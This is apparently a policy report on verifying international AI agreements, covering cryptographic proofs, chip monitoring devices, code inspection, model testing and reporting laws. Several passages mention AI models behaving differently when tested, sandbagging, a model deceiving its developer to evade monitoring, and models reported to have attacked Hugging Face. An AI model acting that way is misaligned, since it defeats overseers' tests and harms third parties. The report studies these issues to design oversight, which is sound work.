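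Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion multiplications, while checking the result takes about 300 million. To hide the numbers, a zero-knowledge system has the Prover commit to them first and then applies related checks to disguised values, so the Verifier learns only that the equation holds.

This makes the Verifier's job easy, but the Prover has the hard job of turning every step of the model into equations and committing to all the intermediate numbers. In 2025, Harack and colleagues called such proofs potentially ideal but impractical at scale.

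### Proofs of inference

Proofs of inference have since improved a great deal. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given reply came from it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, one H100 could prove 110 tokens per second, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

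By comparison, an older system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a single inference by a model with 7 billion weights, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper describes a much faster check, in which the Prover commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals a random sample of them. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds. But the Prover must show the Verifier some of its weights each time, which a company with a secret model may refuse to do.

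FlashProve still takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the chips would need to read the same text, according to Song. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and rounds differently from the real model, so an honest company may occasionally be unable to prove a genuine reply.

Song's own system avoids this by checking random samples of the calculations the chips actually performed. With its standard settings, it guarantees that it will detect errors only when at least half of the computation, measured by computing work, is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computing work. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

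### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates, over a very large number of steps. Most published results concern small models or fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that needs the least computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each LoRA step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the number of added weights. The largest model in these results has 13 billion weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system called VeriLoRA that proved single LoRA steps at that size.

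*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a finished model's test score rather than the training process. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. The amount of computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took.

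| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, cited by Liang and colleagues | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | One LoRA step | 13 billion weights | about 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

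A proof of the score would suit a rule that a model must pass a certain test, but not a rule about training data, because it doesn't show how the model was trained.

Proving a complete training run is still far from practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 90-day run on the same number of chips would take more than 120,000 years.

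FlashProve suggests that this 2025 estimate may now be much too high. If a proof of training had the same overhead per operation as FlashProve's proofs of inference, the 90-day run would take 17 to 23 years to prove. That is still impractical, but the Verifier could ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps instead. Proving 300 of 100,000 steps would then take about a quarter as much computation as the training itself. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a large model at close to that speed, so these figures are only a rough indication of what might become possible.

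Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that relies on such sampling. The developer commits in advance to its training procedure, data and starting weights. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results, and network taps independently hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step at random, and the developer re-runs it and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct. If 1 percent of the numbers in the step were wrong and 4,605 were checked, the error would go undetected with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰.

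They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mainly to make the calculations exactly repeatable, and that a first deployable version would take about 36 months. They have not measured the total added cost, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which they say nobody has done in zero knowledge for a model with even a million weights. That claim fits poorly with their account of VeriLoRA, which covers a backward pass through a model with 13 billion weights, though it updates only a small set of added weights.

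The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. Leading developers rely on the first two, so the initial version would not cover the full training of most of today's leading models.

### Separate devices attached to chips

If the Verifier cannot trust the AI chip, it might trust a simpler device next to it. Petrie and colleagues call their designs for such devices Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A secure processor shares a tamper-detecting enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It can count the chip's operations, hash the training data and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

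The processor could use a published design, so anyone could check it for flaws. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari writes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the device would slow the chip, and rates this approach too as "requires R&D".

The same functions could go inside future AI chips. H100s already count their operations, but the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and software can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. New circuits would be more secure. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, using about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger to resist attack.

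| | Features already in chips | New features in future chips | Separate devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Available now on some leading chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to become widespread | Perhaps several months for simple devices, and under two years to design and test one FlexHEG version |
| Whom the Verifier must trust | The chip's maker | The chip's maker | Potentially nobody on the other side, if both parties inspect or build the device together |
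| Use with existing chips | Recent models only | No | Yes for some versions, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chip |

Time estimates for separate devices vary because they cover different things. Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months includes simple equipment for recording network traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect one version of FlexHEG to take less than two years and to fit existing chips. Petrie and colleagues say reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

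Harack and colleagues favour separate monitoring devices mainly because two rival states could both check them. An advanced AI chip is so complex that nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it, and its makers guard their designs closely. A monitoring device has a narrow task and can use older, simpler chips. The two states could test or manufacture it jointly.

Built-in features would monitor computation where it happens, on the AI chip, while a device outside the chip has to infer part of what goes on inside. Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually give the most complete and precise view. Since AI chips come from few suppliers, a feature added at the factory would reach every new chip. The chips' complexity makes them hard to inspect but also hard to tamper with, at least for anyone without a state's resources.

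Any agreement made in the next few years would have to cover millions of existing chips, which new circuits can't help with. Harack and colleagues suggest running confidential computing and separate devices in parallel, since they rely on different hardware and keys. A Prover would then have to defeat both without triggering an alarm in either.

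## Inspecting code, models and research

Attestation can show that a chip is running approved code, but someone has to read the code before approving it. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Inspectors who have read the source code still need to know that the binary in use came from it.

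They can check this in four steps:

1. They read the source code and judge whether it complies with the rule.
2. They build a binary from that source on a machine they control.
3. They hash this binary and the one the Prover is running, and compare the two hashes.
4. They keep the hash and repeat the comparison later to detect changes.

The comparison needs a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always gives the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible. If the build tools write the date into the binary, building the same source on Monday and Tuesday gives two different hashes, and inspectors can't tell from the hashes whether the date or an added function caused the difference. Developers can prevent this by keeping the recorded date, the order in which the tools process files, and the version of every tool the same for every build. The inspectors also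 have to trust the compiler, because anything it adds appears only in the binary.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests detecting changes made after an inspection with a device, then only an idea, that would periodically hash the system's code and send the hash to the inspectors. A new hash would show that the code had changed but not how, so the inspectors would have to read every update, and an AI developer may change its code every day.

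### Public logs of released software

Apple lets outsiders do part of this checking for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that outside researchers generally can't verify an AI service's promise not to keep certain user data, and that a new software version might start recording the data without anyone noticing.

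Apple publishes hashes of all the code on these servers in an append-only log, a list that it can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. It also publishes the software itself, and users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running a listed version, according to Apple's announcement as reposted on ComputerBase.

In a simple log of this kind, the operator hashes the first release to get a summary, then hashes that summary together with the second release to get a new summary, and so on. Anyone who noted the summary after the tenth release can later recompute it from the log. If the operator has replaced the fourth release in the meantime, the result will not match the summary they noted.

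Even with the log, Apple could write software that keeps users' data. But it would have to publish that software, and researchers might then find the fault. If Apple didn't publish it, users' devices wouldn't connect.

Apple released a security guide, binaries and source code for researchers in October 2024. The system is in regular use, and Apple (2026) published a report with the accounting firm Ernst & Young that covers the controls on setting up its servers from May 2025 to April 2026. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, objects that the build is not reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches the running software. Researchers can still analyse the binaries, but this is slower than reading source code.

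AI developers would not want to publish their training code. They could give the Verifier only hashes of the code and show the code to inspectors under secure conditions. An agreement would also need something in place of the user's device, such as a chip that runs only listed code.

### Huawei's code in Britain

Britain has inspected source code on a large scale for more than a decade. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telecommunications operators. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, had the final say on which products they examined. From 2014, an Oversight Board with members from government, the operators and Huawei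 reported on the work every year.

The centre had unusually good access because Huawei's headquarters had approved its building to hold all of the company's source code. In 2018 the staff completed 39 product evaluations and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

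Matching the source code to the deployed products was much harder. The centre first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei appears to have provided the full code since 2017. By 2018 one product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version. In 2019 the board still could not be confident that the source the centre had examined was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks".

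The cause was how Huawei built its software. The build machines contained leftover code from earlier builds and several copies of the same tools. Some tools were long out of date, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. This is awkward for a treaty, because a failed match looks the same whether the Prover is careless or dishonest.

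The centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019, but each match still required a special project. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that the centre also had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei promised matching builds for all products it sold to British operators from December 2020.

A match does not show whether the code is good. In 2019 Huawei repaired a set of critical vulnerabilities but introduced another major one in the process. The HCSEC Oversight Board found no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

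The centre's work also depended on politics. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new American trade restrictions would leave it unable to give enough assurance about those products.

Huawei cooperated and had a large market to lose, yet the first matches took years. An AI agreement could avoid much of this delay by requiring reproducible builds from the start.

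### Volkswagen's emissions software

Inspectors who can't read the code have to judge a product by its behaviour, which may change during a test. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

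Laboratory measurements of Volkswagen's emissions were accurate, and regulators approved the cars year after year. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its models for the next year, Volkswagen admitted deceiving them. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

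AI models may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody programs them to, because they can learn during training to recognise signs of a test. Inspectors with access to Volkswagen's source code could have searched for the instructions that changed its cars' behaviour during tests, but a model's weights contain no readable instructions. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that evaluators lack techniques that remain reliable as models become more aware of tests, and therefore treats test scores as a reason to investigate further rather than as definitive evidence.

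The closest equivalent of the road test would be to examine a model's answers to real users, for example by replaying a random sample of a data centre's traffic. This could miss a dangerous ability, which may not show in a million conversations if no user asks for it, whereas a polluting car emits pollution on every journey.

### Linking a test to the deployed model

A developer could also have one model tested and release another. To rule this out, the neutral verification facility can hash the weights it tests and put the hash in its result. The developer then has to show that the model serving users has the same hash. Harack and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

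- The Verifier holds commitments to all data that enter the working machines, and the developer shows that the tested model was among them.
- The machines use confidential computing to attest to the model they have loaded.
- The machines stay locked until they receive a signed approval for that particular model.

The third way depends on licensing features that chips do not yet reliably offer. Replays can add a check afterwards.

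The hash should cover more than the weights, because a model's abilities also depend on its standing instructions, the tools it can use and how long it may work on a problem. If the facility tests a model without internet access and the developer then deploys it with a browser, the weights match but the test result may no longer apply. But compressing the weights to save money changes the hash even if the model behaves almost as before. The agreement therefore has to specify which changes require a new test.

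### What a passed test leaves open

It is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, as with a state's capabilities. Suppose a model fails all 300 tasks in a test of a dangerous skill. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the Verifier can be about 95 percent confident that the model would succeed at fewer than 1 percent of such tasks. But a user who made 1,000 independent attempts at a 1 percent success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

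The result also holds only for the methods the testers used. Someone else might get the same model to do more with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Testers can try these things too, but they can't try everything. The model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Scher concludes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

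A rule that a model must pass a named test is much easier to verify than a rule that it must lack a certain ability.

### AI in weapons

For AI in weapons, even inspection is difficult, because few states would let a rival read the software of a military drone. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts that matter to the rule. If a treaty required a human to decide when a drone fires, for example, the states would divide the drone's subsystems into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay secret. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.

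The subsystem that releases the drone's weapons would be a verification zone, and inspectors would trace where its commands can come from. If all of them come from a human operator through inspected subsystems, the drone complies. If any can come from a quarantine zone, inspectors can't rule out that AI controls the weapons.

The zones may have no physical connection, or they may communicate through a checkpoint, a short program that allows only certain commands. A navigation AI could then send target coordinates but not an order to fire. Inspectors would need to read little more than the checkpoint's code.

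Mittelsteadt proposes four further mechanisms, each with a weakness:

| Mechanism | What inspectors would do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inspection | Look for AI chips in the relevant subsystem | Ordinary processors can also run AI, and may be fast enough for a small drone |
| Hashing | Keep a hash of the inspected code and compare it later | Shows that the code changed, but not how |
| Obfuscation | Keep a working copy of the code, scrambled so that people cannot read it | In 2021, undoing the best methods took about a day |
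| Radiation monitoring | Attach a sensor that learns the electronics' normal emissions and reports new patterns | Wear, power lines and radar jamming also change the emissions |

The radiation sensor has some experimental support from research funded by the US military, in which a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time, but nobody had tried it on AI in a weapon. Many existing weapons lack cleanly separated subsystems, so states would have to build the zones into new designs. Mittelsteadt offers all these mechanisms as possibilities for engineers to examine.

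Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, but they expect rules on data centres to be verifiable by then. One reason is that an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures, so even a narrow inspection may make the Prover less secure.

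Another reason is the "software update problem". The owner can change a weapon's software after the inspectors leave, and a mobile device has no data-centre gateway to record the change. Hardware that permanently tied one model to one device might solve this, but it doesn't exist, and it would block the frequent updates that armed forces need.

One proposal requires no speculative technology. The state that owns the weapon would log how it was used, hand over hashes of the logs, and let neutral human analysts examine the contents later, perhaps years after a conflict. The analysts would still learn about the state's operations and equipment, and a rival might not trust proof that arrives so late.

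### Rules on research

Some proposed agreements would restrict AI research as well as computing power, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Research leaves even less physical evidence than training. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. It found that developing around half of the new methods took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days at the speed assumed in earlier examples.

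Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers eventually need larger computers, which are easier to detect. The number of people with the necessary skills is also limited. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

His catalogue, published in June 2026, contains 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, including all three in the last group, prevent violations or support other checks and are not verification in the usual sense. He leaves open which research an agreement should ban.

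| Group | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Research needs few chips and leaves little trace |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans | Inspectors must know that nothing escapes review |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of inference | Covers only chips that the Verifier monitors |
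| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the spread of algorithms and of models that can do AI research | Gives no continuing proof that secret projects have made no progress |

Scher thinks it would be straightforward to introduce whistleblower channels, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed statements from several employees. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Signed statements are cheap, but he thinks they would not work against a highly competent cheat.

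He favours automated code review for declared organisations. An AI system would read all of an organisation's code and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. But the inspectors would need to be sure that every review took place and that nobody could deceive the system. The system would also have to recognise a forbidden new method, which is harder than finding ordinary programming errors.

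Scher also puts a high value on reviewing the methods used in large training runs. A covert group might develop an algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want to use it to train a model in a large, monitored data centre. Inspectors there could spot that the method was new. Such reviews would not stop a group that also did its large-scale training in secret.

Several mechanisms are far from ready, especially those for checking how chips are used. Scher also warns that some "might be undesirable upon further inspection", but does not say which. Without safeguards, governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He sees little risk of such misuse in whistleblower channels.

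AI systems that can do research would change which checks work. A covert project now needs chips and skilled people, who may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, but Scher expects secret data centres to become an even greater problem.

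## What developers and states must report

Inspectors can review code and research only at organisations they know about, and much of that knowledge comes from reports. A report also gives the Verifier a specific claim to test. Suppose a developer declares that a site with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts, spent 90 days on one training run and did nothing else. The site should have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the utility billed it for 30,000, the developer has to explain the difference. Without the declaration, the bill would show only that the site was busy.

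A legal duty to report also makes a false statement a violation in itself. An authority that suspects a secret training run may be able to prove that the developer's figures are wrong, even if it never proves that the run took place. Tax offices rely on the same principle when they prosecute someone for a false return without finding out where the money came from.

### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

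California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have almost the same structure. The European Union's AI Act covers many more companies because some of its duties apply to every general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). The table compares the three laws using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Commission's *Article 52*, *Article 53* and *Article 101*.

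| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP |
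| What they publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises its risk assessments | The same | A summary of the training data |
| What they send to the authorities | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years | Notice within two weeks that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, incident reports, and technical documentation on request |
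| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission and its AI Office, and national authorities in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

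A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Both American laws define these as risks that one incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

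A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes the framework's promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, since vague promises are harder to violate. New York's text requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", while California's does not.

All three laws penalise false information. In California and New York, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

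The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. New York planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that cut them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a third state law, which adds a requirement for independent audits.

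The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). A voluntary code of practice is more specific. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. They also agree to update the report at least every four weeks and to send a final one, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

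The United States had a federal reporting duty for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones, and to share safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws brought back much of the reporting on models, but neither California nor New York requires anyone to report the location or size of a cluster. A Verifier would need that information for an inventory of chips.

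### Computing thresholds

Lawmakers use training computation to decide which models to cover because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in about a month and the American threshold in about ten months.

The American laws add the computation used in any later training to that of the original run. If a developer takes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and applies another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing one project into stages.

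A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest it. *Article 51* gives the Commission the power to change the threshold. The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, since it needs staff to read the reports. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold may also miss dangerous models that use less computing.

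Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold. Neither American law requires a developer to publish how much computation it used, even though that number determines whether the law applies. In Europe, a company that notifies the Commission must show that its model meets the threshold. Its technical documentation must also give the computation, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to the annex reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. These figures are useful for compute accounting, but the authorities see the documentation only on request, and the public does not see it.

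Companies' figures are hard to compare if each company counts differently. The Commission may therefore prescribe methods of calculation that make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". Under a weaker provision in California, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

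### How much companies disclose

Before these laws, companies disclosed most safety information voluntarily. Two groups of researchers have measured how much they disclosed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed marking scheme and gave credit only for conduct that the companies had made public. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders could not check whether a company that scored zero had kept this promise. Its security may still have been good, since companies have good reasons to keep their defences private.

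The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers a wider range of topics. It gives companies one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet, such as stating how much computation they used to train their main model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and how people used the models after release.

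Much of the improvement in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies to submit information. On average, each company disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators. This suggests that companies disclose more when asked precise questions than when they only make a general promise to be open. Neither study checked whether the information was true, so a company could get a perfect score on the index with false statements.

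### California's first year

Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, according to the law's preamble, though not all of them reported consistently. The law added a penalty for ignoring these frameworks.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model had reached that risk level, but the group found no sign of the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

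The case shows that outsiders can test the claims in a published framework, since the Midas Project needed only OpenAI's own documents to raise the question. But the Midas Project could not settle the question, because only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

There is much less public evidence about incidents. Developers report them confidentially, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without company names. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none, unless the developers announce them.

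In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, one of them unreleased, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, KQED reported. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

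- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality, which requires harm on the scale described above;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

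An attack that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars can therefore count only under the fourth part of the definition. New York copied that definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. The European code covers such attacks better because its five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

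### Reporting without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. It relies instead on yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, which its members agreed to exchange in 1986 and expanded in 1991. A state lists its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons programme. A small office in Geneva collects the declarations but does not check whether they are true.

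Many members never file a declaration. For more than thirty years, fewer than half filed in a typical year, and the share passed 50 percent only in the 2020s. A state that doesn't file faces no penalty. Other members also learn very little from a missing declaration, because many of the states that don't file are small countries with little to declare.

The Soviet Union took part when the yearly declarations began in 1987, but its declarations were misleading because they did not reveal its biological weapons programme, the largest in history. It had helped to draft the treaty and was one of the three states that kept the official copies, yet it ran the programme while it was a member. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people,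 and the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union risked little by making its false declarations because nobody had the right to visit the places they described. Governments would also risk little by lying under an AI treaty that only required them to list their data centres and large training runs. A false list would be risky only if the other side could check it against chip sales or power use, or by visiting the sites.

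Supporters reply that declarations were never meant to catch a determined cheat. To fill in the forms each year, a government has to make some office responsible and find out what its own laboratories are doing. The forms also give other states a routine occasion to ask questions. In 1992 Russia used the form for past programmes to admit to the Soviet one, although other governments considered its account incomplete. An AI agreement could have these benefits years before inspectors or network taps were ready. But the benefits depend on governments wanting to comply, so declarations reveal little about those that don't.

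### Incident alerts between the United States and China

Governments have begun to discuss reporting to each other on AI. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks, although these are the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

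The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date, place or format. By the next day, China had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) notes that China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the officials had discussed issues "relating to AI". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents after the two presidents met later that week.

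In their remarks at the September talks, the officials did not define which incidents affect national security, set a deadline for reporting them or describe what a notice would contain. How well such a channel works would depend largely on these details. Without a shared definition, each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing event does not qualify.

Even a loose arrangement could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company lost control of a model and it began attacking American hospitals, a quick call might persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered the attack. American officials would still have to judge whether the explanation was true, but they could compare its details, such as which model was involved and when the attack began, with their own intelligence.

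In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up alert procedures, and review past incidents. They base it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks between the two governments can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides benefit.

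Governments are most tempted to close an emergency channel when relations are bad, which is also when it is most useful. For example, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024.

### Stronger norms

Stronger reporting duties would have to cover models that a developer uses but has not released, which are the most obvious gap in the present duties. In California and New York, a developer must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others. An internal model needs no such report, even if it is more capable than anything on the market. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an internal model can already do damage. The confidential summaries cover the developer's risk assessments but do not have to list its models.

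A stronger norm would require developers to notify the authority before they start using a new model extensively inside the company, and to include the model's test results. The European two-week notice comes closer to this, because the period can start as soon as a company knows that a model will cross the threshold. If a rule is meant to stop a dangerous model from being trained at all, the developer would have to declare the training run in advance, because even a report at the start of internal use would come too late.

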